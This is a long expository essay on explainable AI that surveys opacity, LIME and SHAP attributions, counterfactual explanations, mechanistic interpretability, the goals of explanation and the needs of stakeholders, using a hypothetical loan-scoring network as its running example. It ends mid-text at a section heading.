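# Safety, trustworthiness, reliability and fairness as goals of explaining AI

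## Opaque AI systems and the ways of explaining them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that aims to make AI systems understandable to the people who build, use, regulate or live with them. The first "expert systems" were easier to explain because people wrote their rules, and a system could justify its advice by listing the rules that applied. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a system that recommends a tax cut because the country has high inflation and a trade deficit, the two conditions its rules require. In machine learning, developers instead choose a general form for the system and run a training procedure that adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. An artificial neural network, which passes an input through many layers of simple arithmetic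 units, can have billions of these numbers. Its developers can inspect every one and still be unable to say why the network rejected one loan application and accepted another.

Most people want explanations of AI systems because they hope these will help them get, or at least recognise, a system that is safe, reliable, fair or worthy of trust. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, call these goals desiderata, meaning properties or results that people want from an AI system. Whether an explanation helps achieve any of them depends a good deal on what is hidden, from whom, and what kind of explanation that person receives.

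### Opacity

Philosophers call a system of this sort opaque, and most start from a definition developed in the study of computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements. The same system can therefore be opaque to a customer but not to an engineer, and it can stop being opaque to someone who learns more about it. Which elements are relevant also varies between people. Humphreys points out that one reader of a mathematical proof may need a certain step to justify the theorem, while another finds the step too trivial to count. He calls a process essentially opaque to a person if, given the kind of being that person is, they could never know all of its relevant elements. He thought most simulations are essentially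 opaque to humans because they run too many computations too fast.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, found the definition unclear because there is no natural way to divide a computation into elements. The same computation can be described as a single act of solving some equations or as a vast number of additions. The first description has so few elements that a scientist may well know them all. Nobody could know every addition in the second, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant to anything. Beisbart also rejected letting the person's interests decide which elements matter, since a process would then not be opaque to anyone who did not care how it worked. He proposed that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

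Kästner and Crook nonetheless keep Humphreys's definition for AI and tie relevance to a person's goals. This seems the more useful choice for systems that make decisions about people. A borrower who is refused a loan may not be curious about software and still need to know which facts counted against her before she can do anything about the refusal, so the objection about indifference has less force. The problem of grain remains whenever researchers have to decide what counts as a part of a network. From here on, opacity means that a person does not know the elements of a system that matter for that person's purposes.

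A hypothetical lender uses a neural network to predict how likely each applicant is to repay, and approves anyone whose predicted chance is at least 0.80. It refuses an applicant who scores 0.74. The network has four inputs: her record of missed payments, her debt ratio (the share of her income that goes on repaying debts), her income and her postcode.

There are several possible reasons why the applicant doesn't know how the 0.74 came about. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical skill, and an opacity that arises from machine learning itself and the scale on which it operates. The lender may withhold its model as a trade secret, or for fear that applicants would game the score, and disclosure would solve that. If the applicant obtains the model but lacks the training to read it, an expert can help her. But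 the network is too complex even for the lender's own data scientists to understand, although they have both the model and the training. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term "black box" both for functions too complicated for anyone to comprehend and for proprietary ones. The two need different remedies, because a law that forced lenders to publish their models would help a lot with a secret scorecard of ten lines but very little with a network of a billion parameters.

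### Feature attribution

Much of XAI leaves the complicated system as it is and produces an account of its outputs afterwards, by a separate method. Researchers call this post hoc explanation. One common variety, feature attribution, gives each input a share of the credit for an output. The lender's average prediction is 0.85, and for the refused applicant an attribution might run:

0.85 (baseline) − 0.07 (missed payments) − 0.05 (debt ratio) + 0.02 (income) − 0.01 (postcode) = 0.74

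There are several ways of arriving at such numbers. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs no access to the inside of a system, only the chance to submit inputs and see outputs. LIME starts from the one case that needs explaining and generates thousands of variants of it. For a text it deletes some of the words, for an image it greys out some patches, and for a loan application one could swap some of the applicant's details for other values. It submits every variant to the original model and records the score. It then gives each variant a weight that shrinks with distance from the real case, and fits to the weighted results a model simple enough for a person to take in, typically a linear one with a handful of inputs. In symbols, LIME picks the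 simple model *g* that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where *f* is the original model, *π<sub>x</sub>* is the weighting by closeness to the case *x*, *L* measures how badly *g* matches *f* among the nearby variants, and *Ω* is a penalty for complexity. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. The idea resembles laying a ruler along a short stretch of a winding coastline: the straight edge is wrong about the coast and roughly right about the stretch. Where the model bends sharply even close to the case, no straight edge will fit, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge.

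"'Why Should I Trust You?': Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier" applies LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94% of held-out examples right. LIME revealed a problem that the accuracy figure alone did not show. For one post, it gave high weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either Christianity or atheism. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

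LIME leaves its user to choose how fast the weights fall off with distance and how heavily to penalise complexity, and different choices give different shares. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) took a principled answer from game theory. Their method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), uses a rule that Shapley developed for cooperative games in 1953, as the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* notes. The rule divides a joint result among players when each player's value depends on who else is playing.

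Inputs to a model often depend on each other in just this way. Suppose that the applicant's debt ratio of 45% lowers the prediction by 0.03 when her payment record is unknown, and by 0.07 once the model also has her missed payments, because the combination is worse than the sum of its parts. Neither number has a better claim than the other to be "the" contribution of the debt ratio. The Shapley value averages over all the combinations of other inputs that might already be in place:

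$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Here *F* is the full set of inputs, *S* is any subset that leaves out input *i*, and *f(S)* is the model's prediction when only the inputs in *S* are known. The bracket is the change in the prediction when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The lender's four inputs have 24 orderings, and missed payments come before the debt ratio in half of them. If income and postcode do not change the effect of either input, the debt ratio's share is midway between −0.03 and −0.07, which is the −0.05 in the attribution above. The same averaging changes the figure for missed payments from −0.05 on their own to −0.07, so the two inputs share the extra effect of their combination equally.

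Most models cannot run with an input missing, so an unknown input needs a substitute value. The chapter *Shapley Values*, from another online textbook, describes drawing substitutes at random from the dataset, here the details of other applicants, and averaging the results. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that add up inputs in this way, only the Shapley formula meets three conditions together: the shares sum exactly to the output, an absent input gets a share of zero, and an input's share never falls when the model changes to depend on it at least as much as before. The number of subsets grows from 16 with four inputs to more than a million with twenty, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample. One of Lundberg and Lee's estimators, Kernel SHAP, is a version of LIME with the weights chosen so that it produces Shapley values.

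### Counterfactual explanations

The applicant may care less about how much each input contributed to her rejection than about what would have got her the loan. A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the output. For example, with a debt ratio of 35% instead of 45%, and everything else the same, she would have scored 0.81 and passed. Wachter and colleagues, who proposed this form of explanation for automated decisions, stress that it describes how a decision depends on external facts, not the system's internal logic. A lender could issue one without revealing its model, and the applicant could understand it without training.

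Wachter and colleagues borrow the "closest possible world" from philosophy, meaning the smallest change that yields the better outcome. But there is no neutral way to decide which change is smallest, because that can require comparing, say, ten points of debt ratio with a thousand pounds of income. Several counterfactuals can also be true at once. The applicant would also have scored 0.83 with her present debts and an ordinary payment record, but this is of little use to her because she cannot undo a missed payment. Wachter and colleagues therefore often prefer a varied set of counterfactuals, chosen for what the person can change, to the single nearest one.

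Attributions and counterfactuals can seem to disagree because an attribution divides the combined effect of features among them, while a counterfactual changes one feature and holds the others fixed. For the applicant, paying off debt is enough, even with her missed payments still on file. If 35% is about average for this lender's customers, moving her debt ratio to that level raises the model's output by the full 0.07. If she read the attribution as a list of things to fix, she would add back only the 0.05 for her debt ratio, arrive at 0.79 and wrongly conclude that paying off debt could not be enough.

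### Readable models, inner workings and stated reasons

The lender could also replace the network with a model that a person can read directly. Such a model might consist of three rules: an applicant with missed payments and a debt ratio above 40% scores 0.74, an applicant with only one of these scores 0.81, and everyone else scores 0.90. The rules are the explanation, so the lender needs no second method to produce one. Rudin describes a real model of this size that uses age and the number of past crimes to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts that requires more than 130 factors. Lipton (2016) writes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, a simple statistical technique, and cites ease of interpretation as a reason.

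A model can have a simple form and still be hard for a person to understand. Lipton's strictest test is whether someone could work through every calculation from the inputs in reasonable time. A very deep decision tree or a linear model with thousands of inputs fails it. Even a short linear formula can mislead. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) explains that people interpret such a formula by the size and sign of its coefficients, which becomes unreliable when the inputs are correlated, as income and postcode usually are.

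Researchers in mechanistic interpretability keep the network and try to find out how it works. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines the field as the search for the causal mechanisms that produce a model's behaviour, rather than only correlations between its inputs and outputs. It is mainly for researchers and developers. Kästner and Crook compare it to biology. Investigators look for patterns, divide the system into working parts, locate those parts and interfere with them to see what happens. In the lender's network, they might find a group of units that becomes active only when missed payments and a high debt ratio occur together. If switching the group off raised the applicant's score from 0.74 to 0.78 but did not change the scores of applicants without that combination, the investigators would have good evidence that the network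 computes the extra penalty there. How much of a large network anyone can map this way is a question for safety research.

A language model, a network trained to produce text, can also be asked to explain its decision. Given the same application, it might recommend refusal and add that recent missed payments on top of heavy debts make repayment doubtful. This reply is fluent, fits the case and is easy to obtain. But it is more text from the same network, and no calculation ties it to the decision in the way that the four shares add up to 0.74. Lipton classes explanations in natural language as post hoc and compares them with those of people, who may decide by one process and explain themselves by another. Every post hoc method raises some version of this doubt about whether its account is true of the system.

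### One decision or the whole system

Explanations also differ in how much of a system they cover. The literature calls the shares of the 0.74 and the 35% counterfactual local explanations, because they concern a single applicant. A global method describes the model as a whole. To draw a partial dependence plot, for instance, the lender's analysts would set every customer's debt ratio to 20%, average the predictions, do the same at 25% and so on, and join the results into a curve. Neither kind of explanation can replace the other. The curve would show that a debt ratio of 45% counts 0.03 against customers on average, but it counts 0.07 against the refused applicant. Conversely, Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME's simple model may fit well around one case and badly everywhere else.

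Kästner and Crook add the term "holistic" for an explanation that captures the entire functional structure of a trained model, meaning all its working parts and how they jointly turn inputs into outputs. A partial dependence plot is global but far from holistic, because it shows the average effect of one input without showing how the network produces that effect. In 2024, Kästner and Crook judged that no existing XAI method came close to providing a holistic explanation, which they regard as the aim of mechanistic interpretability.

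### "Explainable" and "interpretable"

Researchers have never agreed on what "interpretable" and "explainable" mean. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions in the literature: that a model must be interpretable before it can be explainable, that explainable models are interpretable but interpretable models are not always explainable, and that the words mean the same thing. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people from industry and academia, seven of whom thought the terms interchangeable. Williams and colleagues also use them interchangeably. Rudin sharply distinguishes them, using "interpretable" for models that people can read from the start and "explainable" for black boxes that come with a second model to account for them. Rudin would prefer to call the second model's output a summary of predictions.

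Rudin's distinction is real, but the terms are used too inconsistently to express it. From here on, "explainability" means the degree to which someone can make a system understandable to a given person for a given purpose, by any of the methods above. A model is "readable" if a person can follow it without an additional explanation method. "Interpretability" appears only in the term "mechanistic interpretability" and where a source uses the word.

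## How an explanation is supposed to serve a goal

The refused applicant wants credit or, failing that, a decision she can accept as fair. An attribution that splits her 0.74 into four shares gives her neither. It can help her only through further steps. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) sets out these steps in a model that covers every kind of goal and explanation.

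### From a method to a goal

In the model, an explanation method produces information about a system, which a person uses to understand the system better. That understanding affects how far the system satisfies a desideratum, which may belong to a user, a developer, a company that deploys the system, a regulator or someone the system affects. The process starts when a desideratum is unmet. If it is still unmet at the end, that is a reason to revise the method or the information.

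Suppose the lender employs a loan officer who may overrule the network. SHAP gives her the four shares for the refused applicant. She sees that missed payments counted most against the applicant, and she knows from the file that a bank's error caused them. She understands that the 0.74 depends heavily on a misleading input, so she can decide not to rely on that score. The process could have failed at any point. The shares might have been wrong, or she might have misread them as a list of things to fix. She might have understood everything but had no authority to overrule the network.

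Langer and colleagues argue that the other benefits of explanation depend on understanding, so they object to treating it as one benefit among many. Researchers therefore need to measure understanding separately. They can examine a person's mental model, the internal picture that lets someone predict what a system will do. An experimenter might show the loan officer a new application and ask what the network would predict, or how the prediction would change if the applicant's income were lower. Tasks like these can reveal when people mistakenly think they understand a system.

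Context affects the last two links of the chain, from explanation to understanding and from understanding to the goal. Technical detail that helps an expert developer can confuse a novice, and a person under time pressure may learn less from the same explanation. Langer and colleagues cite an experiment by Kizilcec in which explanations changed people's views of a process's fairness only when the outcome had violated their expectations. An applicant who expected approval and got it might not care how the network reached its score.

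A regulator often does not handle the lender's network and instead relies on a developer to run the explanation method and report the results. The developer must understand the network well enough to explain it before the regulator can understand it through the developer's account. The regulator's knowledge therefore depends on the developer's competence and honesty as well as on the method, which is a serious weakness if the developer works for the lender.

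### How much of this anyone had tested

Langer and colleagues also reviewed the literature. They found more than 100 peer-reviewed publications that presented explainability as indispensable to one or more of 29 desiderata, and sorted them by whether they had tested the claim. These are the numbers of publications for five of the goals:

| Goal | Claim without a test | Positive evidence | Mixed evidence | Inconclusive evidence |
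|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomy | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trustworthiness | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fairness | 31 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Trust | 67 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

"Mixed" covers, for example, a publication in which some explanations helped and others had no effect. "Inconclusive" covers results that were not statistically significant. Of the 78 publications on trust, 11 tested the claim and two found clear support for it. Debugging, a goal of developers, had slightly more support, with three positive results and 26 untested claims.

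The untested claims may still be true, and Langer and colleagues describe their list as a set of examples, so they may have left out tests that existed in 2021. But the table shows how readily researchers asserted these benefits. Seven of the publications claim that explanations make AI systems safer, and none of the seven tested that claim.

A later and much larger search suggests the habit has persisted. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers on explainability. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback", and 128 of these, or 0.7% of the total, reported a study with human participants. The true share is probably higher, because the search relied on particular phrases and omitted the common phrase "user study". Suh and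 colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%.

Their closer reading of the smaller set provides stronger evidence. After they removed 16 off-topic papers, 109 of the remaining 237 had no human evaluation, although their titles or abstracts used terms that suggested one. Many of the studies that did involve people only asked them whether they found the output explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative. These methods measure opinions of an explanation and do not establish that anyone understood the system, let alone that the understanding made a decision safer or fairer.

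### Knowing and having

Langer and colleagues distinguish two ways to satisfy a desideratum for a system, such as fairness. It is epistemically satisfied for someone who can tell whether, and to what extent, the system is fair, and substantially satisfied if the system actually is fair. They argue that explanation can contribute to epistemic satisfaction for every desideratum, but to substantial satisfaction only for some.

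Suppose a regulator obtains attributions for several thousand of the lender's past applicants. In districts where most residents belong to one ethnic minority, the postcode lowers the score by 0.04 on average, and elsewhere it lowers it by almost nothing. The postcode is a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected attribute such as ethnicity. An applicant from one of these districts who would otherwise have scored 0.82 scores 0.78, and the lender refuses the application. If the law counts this as discrimination, the regulator has enough evidence to judge the network unfair.

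The next morning, the network scores another applicant from the same district in the same way. The regulator has epistemic satisfaction because it can tell whether the network is fair, even though the network is not. The applicant has gained nothing. For her to benefit, the regulator must be able and willing to order a change, and the lender's developers must find one that works. The explanation can show the developers where to start, which is why Langer and colleagues say that it serves such goals indirectly. Conversely, a network can treat applicants fairly even when nobody can assess it and the regulator therefore cannot certify it.

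Autonomy is different because understanding may itself achieve the goal. If the network gives the loan officer only a score, she can follow it or overrule it, but she can't weigh the reasons for it against her own. Once she knows that the missed payments drove the score, she can accept how the network assessed the applicant's debts, reject how it assessed the payment record, and reach a decision that is more fully her own. Knowing this shows her how much room she has for her own judgment and also gives her more of it. This argument about what autonomy consists in is persuasive, but it assumes that the explanation is true and that her employer lets her act on it. If the employer penalises every override, a better explanation will mostly show her how little autonomy she has.

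Many goals lie between these cases. An explanation can make a system somewhat easier to use, but if the system is badly designed, its developers may have to rebuild it. Trust is harder to place because Langer and colleagues describe it in two ways. They treat a person's actual trust as the substantial side of the goal, and note that understanding can reduce it by revealing where a system fails. On that reading, a good explanation of a bad system works against the goal. But their table describes the goal as appropriate trust, and a user who stops trusting an unreliable system has come closer to that.

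The distinction helps when an explanation seems to have failed. If the regulator still cannot tell whether the network is fair, the explanation may need improving or presenting another way. Once the regulator can tell that the network is unfair, further work on the explanation is useful only if it helps the developers fix the network.

### The argument for explanation as a means

Lawmakers also treat transparency as a means. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, found that in the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, its purpose was to support wider values such as accountability and human rights. A means is worth having only if it works and nothing else does the job as well for less. The general case for explainability therefore needs four premises:

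1. The goal matters.
2. Someone must understand the system in order to reach the goal, or to know whether the system meets it.
3. The available explanations give that person the understanding required.
4. No cheaper means does as well.

If all four hold, there is a good reason to make the system explainable to that person. The argument has to be made separately for each goal and each person, because explainability is relative to both.

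People sometimes want things from AI systems that they should not get. Langer and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants an autonomous car to favour the driver's survival in an unavoidable accident, even when neither morality nor the law can justify that choice. Goals can also conflict. A job candidate who scores badly on a selection test understandably wants to know why, but a full answer may let later candidates game the test, making it useless. In an earlier study by Langer and others, extra information about an automated hiring system made it seem more transparent but also made people less accepting of it. A regulator who wanted transparency would count that as a success, but the company that had bought the system might not.

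Lipton observes that if trust in a model is just confidence that it will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model should earn it, and interpretability "would serve no purpose". Accuracy can be measured without knowing how the model works. But this argument seems to fail when the score used to test a model does not capture what people care about in practice, which is when Lipton says they want explanations. He describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The prediction matched the data because hospitals had treated these patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment that had kept them alive. A doctor who saw how the model treated asthma might well have noticed this problem, which a high score on past cases would not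 have revealed.

The premise could also mean either that people need to understand a system or only that they would benefit from understanding it. If understanding is necessary, the only alternatives to an explanation are other ways of coming to understand the system, such as training or good documentation. If understanding merely helps, the alternatives also include measures that don't require it, and the claim that nothing easier would do becomes much harder to defend. Advocates of explainability tend to need the claim that understanding is necessary, but their evidence often shows only that it helps.

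An explanation doesn't always give people the understanding it is meant to. It may be false about the system and leave them confidently wrong, or it may be true but useless to the person who receives it. Langer and colleagues judge that the output of both readable models and post hoc methods often makes sense only to developers and other experts, so an applicant may need someone to interpret it. Hardware presents a similar difficulty. *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (Speith, Speith and colleagues, 2023) applied the same model to microchips and surveyed 18 hardware experts, whose answers suggested that none of the five approaches offered would work well for end users. Expertise doesn't guarantee understanding either, since Suh and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialists greatly overestimated their understanding of explanation methods they had helped design.

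**Is there a simpler method?** The regulator could compare the lender's approval rates for different ethnic groups without any explanation of the network. If the network approved 70% of applicants in one group and 50% in another, the regulator would know that there was a gap to investigate. It would not know whether postcode, income or payment history accounted for the gap, which the developers would want to know when repairing the model. An explanation can therefore take more work than necessary to reveal that something may be wrong, but still be a good way to find out what to change. Explanations take developers' time and can have other drawbacks. A disclosure that helps honest applicants may help others manipulate the score, and Langer and colleagues warn that a readable model can predict less well, although Rudin's example of re-arrest prediction shows that this is not always so.

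A broad enough definition of explanation would make this last premise impossible to refute. Speith and colleagues count certification and testing among their approaches to explainable hardware, because these provide information about a chip. If a passed test is an explanation, testing can never be an alternative to explanation. The argument is substantial only if "explanation" means an account of how or why a system produces its outputs, and tests of whether those outputs are good count as alternatives.

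### Which goals depend on which

Goals can depend on each other, though the argument treats them one at a time. A court that relies on a false explanation of a lender's decision may be unable to hold the lender accountable for it. Zhang, Wang and Hermanns (2026) complain in *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* that earlier lists, including the one Hermanns helped Langer compile, present such goals as equals. Researchers then expect a single method to satisfy all of them at once, and have no obvious place to begin.

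Their taxonomy sorts more than 40 desiderata by three questions, one of which is what the desideratum constrains, its "target". Fairness applies to the AI system, and faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches what the system computes, applies to the explanation method. Simplicity applies to the explanation itself, trust to people, and accountability to institutions. The target indicates who has to act. Zhang and colleagues warn against trying to fix a biased system by improving the interface that explains it. The regulator would make this mistake by asking the lender for clearer attributions without requiring changes to the network.

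Desiderata also differ in their purpose. A desideratum may provide knowledge, guide action, protect people from harm, shape their experience of the system, or support a moral or legal justification. Finally, desiderata differ in how people justify them. Accuracy rests on measurement, simplicity on its usefulness for some further end, and autonomy on an ethical commitment. Legal compliance is a higher-order desideratum because it governs which others are legitimate and how far they extend.

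Zhang and colleagues then draw graphs of how the desiderata depend on each other. An arrow runs from A to B if A must be in place before anyone can meaningfully pursue B. The arrows are meant as practical prerequisites, not strict logical or causal relations.

One of their two worked cases is a mandatory audit that an AI system must pass before it can enter the market. The audit's goals, legal compliance and informed consent, are at the end of the graph. Both depend on the system's robustness, resilience (which covers security and safety), privacy, fairness, generalisation to new cases and performance. Before auditors can establish any of these properties, they must be able to obtain an explanation, understand it and learn something about the system from it.

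If the lender needed such an audit, its auditors might start with attributions they could read, discover the effect of the postcode, conclude that the network was unfair and refuse to certify it. If they reached no conclusion, they could work back along the arrows to find out why. Perhaps they never received explanations for the districts concerned, or received explanations that only the lender's data scientists could follow.

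The graph's arrows make sense as a claim about what the auditors can justify, or in Langer's terms about epistemic satisfaction. They would be wrong as a claim about the network itself, because a network can be fair even if nobody has ever understood an explanation of it. Zhang and colleagues come close to making this distinction when they discuss resilience. In their other case, where a person oversees a system in operation, they classify resilience as protective because its purpose is to prevent harm. In the audit, they reinterpret it as epistemic because the auditors need to know whether the system is resilient.

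Zhang and colleagues then assess how feasible each part of the graph is by looking for a clear definition, a formal statement, an algorithm that can implement it and a way to measure success. They find that researchers can formalise and evaluate an explanation's faithfulness, accessibility, stability and use in detecting bias. Most of the system's own properties also have established measures, but these do not involve explanations. Researchers have largely not explored how an explanation could demonstrate or certify that a system has properties such as robustness or privacy protection, with fairness the main exception.

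This finding weakens the graph that produced it. If auditors can measure robustness directly, it is unclear why they must first understand an explanation of the network, and a direct test may take less work. Zhang and colleagues instead treat the gaps as research tasks. They want regulators and researchers to agree on the minimum that an audited system must satisfy, and to work out which explanation techniques are relevant to which system properties. They also call for studies of what makes an explanation understandable to an auditor. The results would inform structured audit reports that record the evidence, assumptions and limitations behind each claim.

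The taxonomy rests on its authors' judgment, as they acknowledge. They come from computer science and philosophy, classified each desideratum from their reading of the literature, and discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. They describe the two graphs as only one of many possible analyses. Their treatment of fairness shows how much room there is for interpretation. In their general account, fairness is a standard example of an ethical commitment, but when they classify a particular study of fairness audits, they move it to the higher order because, they argue, some formal definitions of fairness are incompatible and someone has to choose between them.

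The direction of the arrows is also unsettled. According to the general instructions, demands on explanations usually presuppose demands on the system, which are grounded in human and institutional demands. In both graphs, the arrows run the other way, from explanations through the system to people or institutions. The instructions may follow the order in which people justify their demands, and the graphs the order in which those demands can be met, but Zhang and colleagues do not say so.

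Other researchers also think such goals form some kind of order. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, proposes seven desiderata for explanations and notes that they cannot always be separated. Its example is a saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of a picture that mattered to a model. A map that highlights the whole picture leaves out nothing relevant, but it is not concise and probably incorrect, so a high score for completeness would be worthless on its own. The review suggests "some hierarchy" among the desiderata and says their weight will vary with the use. Zhang and colleagues offer their arrows as a conceptual model and have not tested them. A test might give some auditors better explanations than others and compare how often each group correctly identifies an unfair system.

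## Different stakeholders and the explanations they need

Five groups of people have a stake in the lender's network. Developers build and maintain it. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, here the lender, whose managers answer for the results. Users, such as the loan officer, work with its scores. Decision subjects are the people it scores, and regulators check that it complies with the law. These groups need different explanations because they have different things to do:

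| Stakeholder | Task | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Repair and improve the network | Which parts of it produce the extra penalty for missed payments combined with heavy debts |
| Deployer | Decide whether to rely on it | Whether it agrees with what experienced lenders know, and will still work on next year's applicants |
| User | Follow or overrule a score | Whether this 0.74 depends on a fact she has reason to doubt |
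| Decision subject | Get the loan or contest the refusal | Which facts counted against her and what she could change |
| Regulator | Enforce the law | Whether the network treats some groups worse, and through which inputs |

One person can hold several of these roles, and researchers divide them in different ways. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) groups an insurer's director, the employees who operate its AI tool and the clients who buy its policies into one community of users. For the lender, this grouping would hide the important fact that the loan officer, unlike the applicant, can overrule the score.

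An explanation that suits one of these people can be useless to another. The four shares of the 0.74 helped the loan officer but could mislead the applicant about how to get the loan. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, imagine a worse case, where a bank sends a refused applicant the 100 most important features even though $200 more income would have got her the loan. She needs that counterfactual, but it wouldn't show the developers which parts of the network to change.

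### Questions that go with a role

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) explains these differences by matching each role to a type of question. His example is also a system that assesses loan applicants, and he takes the four types of question from David Marr's work on how to explain vision. A what-question is about which outputs the system produces from which inputs. A why-question is about what pattern in the world the system has learned, and whether that pattern makes its outputs appropriate. A how-question concerns the steps between input and output, and a where-question concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps.

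A bank teller who types in applications mainly needs answers to what-questions, such as what format the date of birth must be in. Zednik assigns why-questions to the employee who acts on the score, the applicant, the regulator, and the past borrowers whose records trained the system. How- and where-questions are mostly for developers, who might discover, for example, that the system has formed an internal category roughly meaning "foolhardy" and then try to alter it.

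Zednik illustrates the difference between explaining what a system does and explaining why it does it with a story, probably apocryphal, about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. It sorted the photographs correctly, but the friendly tanks had all been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud. An accurate description of its inputs and outputs would have reassured everyone. Explaining why it produced those outputs would have revealed that it had learned to recognise the weather, which a commander would need to know before deciding whether to fire.

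On this view, several stakeholders can get what they need without anyone looking inside the system, because the answer to a why-question concerns the world outside it. Zednik concludes that there are many "Black Box Problems", and that developers may have solved the problem for one person but not for another.

This matching of stakeholders to questions is a useful first guide, but it is slightly too simple. The counterfactual about the 35% debt ratio describes which output follows from which input, so it seems to answer a what-question by Zednik's definitions, but the applicant needs it more than the teller does. A regulator who finds that postcode lowers scores in some districts may also have to ask how the network uses it before judging whether the lender's proposed repair will work.

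### Whether an explanation must be literally true

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives three reasons why researchers should aim at understanding rather than explanation in the traditional philosophical sense. First, traditional explanations must be true, and he thinks nobody has enough access to the causes inside an opaque network to give a true account of a particular decision. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to gain this access. Second, a science student can hope to master the experts' explanations one day, but a doctor or parole officer who uses an AI system is not expected to become a computer scientist, so the account has to suit what they already know. Third, trusting a system means deciding to act on its output, and that decision depends on a person's goals, resources and attitude to risk as well as on any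 explanation.

Páez argues that understanding can come from partly false representations. A subway map distorts the distances between stations and the paths of the tunnels, but passengers can rely on it because it has the right lines, stations and intersections. A simple model that approximates a neural network can work the same way if it fits the network well enough, its limits are clear and the person using it can understand it.

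How much distortion is acceptable in an explanation depends on who uses it. Suppose the lender summarises its network in three rules about missed payments and debt ratio, and leaves out postcode because it hardly affects most scores. The summary may be good enough for a loan officer who handles ordinary applications, but it would badly mislead the regulator, who wants to know about the few districts where postcode lowers scores by 0.04.

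Páez accepts some useful simplifications but rejects what he calls purely functional understanding, in which people know only how outputs vary with inputs. He thinks that changing a few inputs and watching the score gives someone a weak basis for predicting other cases. Without some grasp of how the model works, people cannot tell whether patterns in past data will continue to hold, or assign responsibility for an unexpected and harmful decision.

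Páez disagrees with Zednik, who thinks that applicants can get their answers without anyone looking inside the network. Zednik seems to be right about the refused applicant. If she learns that a debt ratio of 35% would get her the loan, and the lender keeps to that, she loses little by not knowing the mechanism. Páez's objection is stronger for the deployer and the regulator, who have to judge how the network will treat people unlike the lender's past customers. He concedes that the owners and users of a film recommendation system, though not its developers, may not need to understand its mechanism.

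Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, go further than Páez and hold that even whether an explanation must be true depends on its purpose. For them, a good explanation gives its audience information that lets them draw the inferences they need. Suppose a system predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, and the relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. If the only purpose were to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, information about the stars would count as a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but reply that coherence is rarely the only purpose, and that offering the relatives nothing else would be paternalistic and possibly manipulative.

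Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, starts from the opposite demand, using the example of Nora, a competent job candidate whom an algorithm rejects. Nora wants an explanation that is empirically or mathematically true, not merely a story that makes sense of events. In practice, the disagreement matters less for decisions like Nora's or the lender's, because people must draw correct inferences about the system to contest a refusal, repair a network or enforce a law. They therefore need an account that is true in the respects they rely on.

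Páez also says in a footnote that pragmatic theories, which judge an explanation by its audience, lack any objectivity. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) presents this as a dilemma. A correct explanation is pointless if its listener cannot grasp it, so AI needs a pragmatic theory, but one that is not merely subjective. Nyrup and Robinson answer that the quality of an explanation becomes objective once someone has specified the audience and the purpose. They compare it to height, since 180 centimetres is tall for a miner and short for a basketball player, regardless of anyone's opinion. This is a good reply to the charge of subjectivity, but it leaves open who gets to specify the purpose.

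### Who sets the purpose

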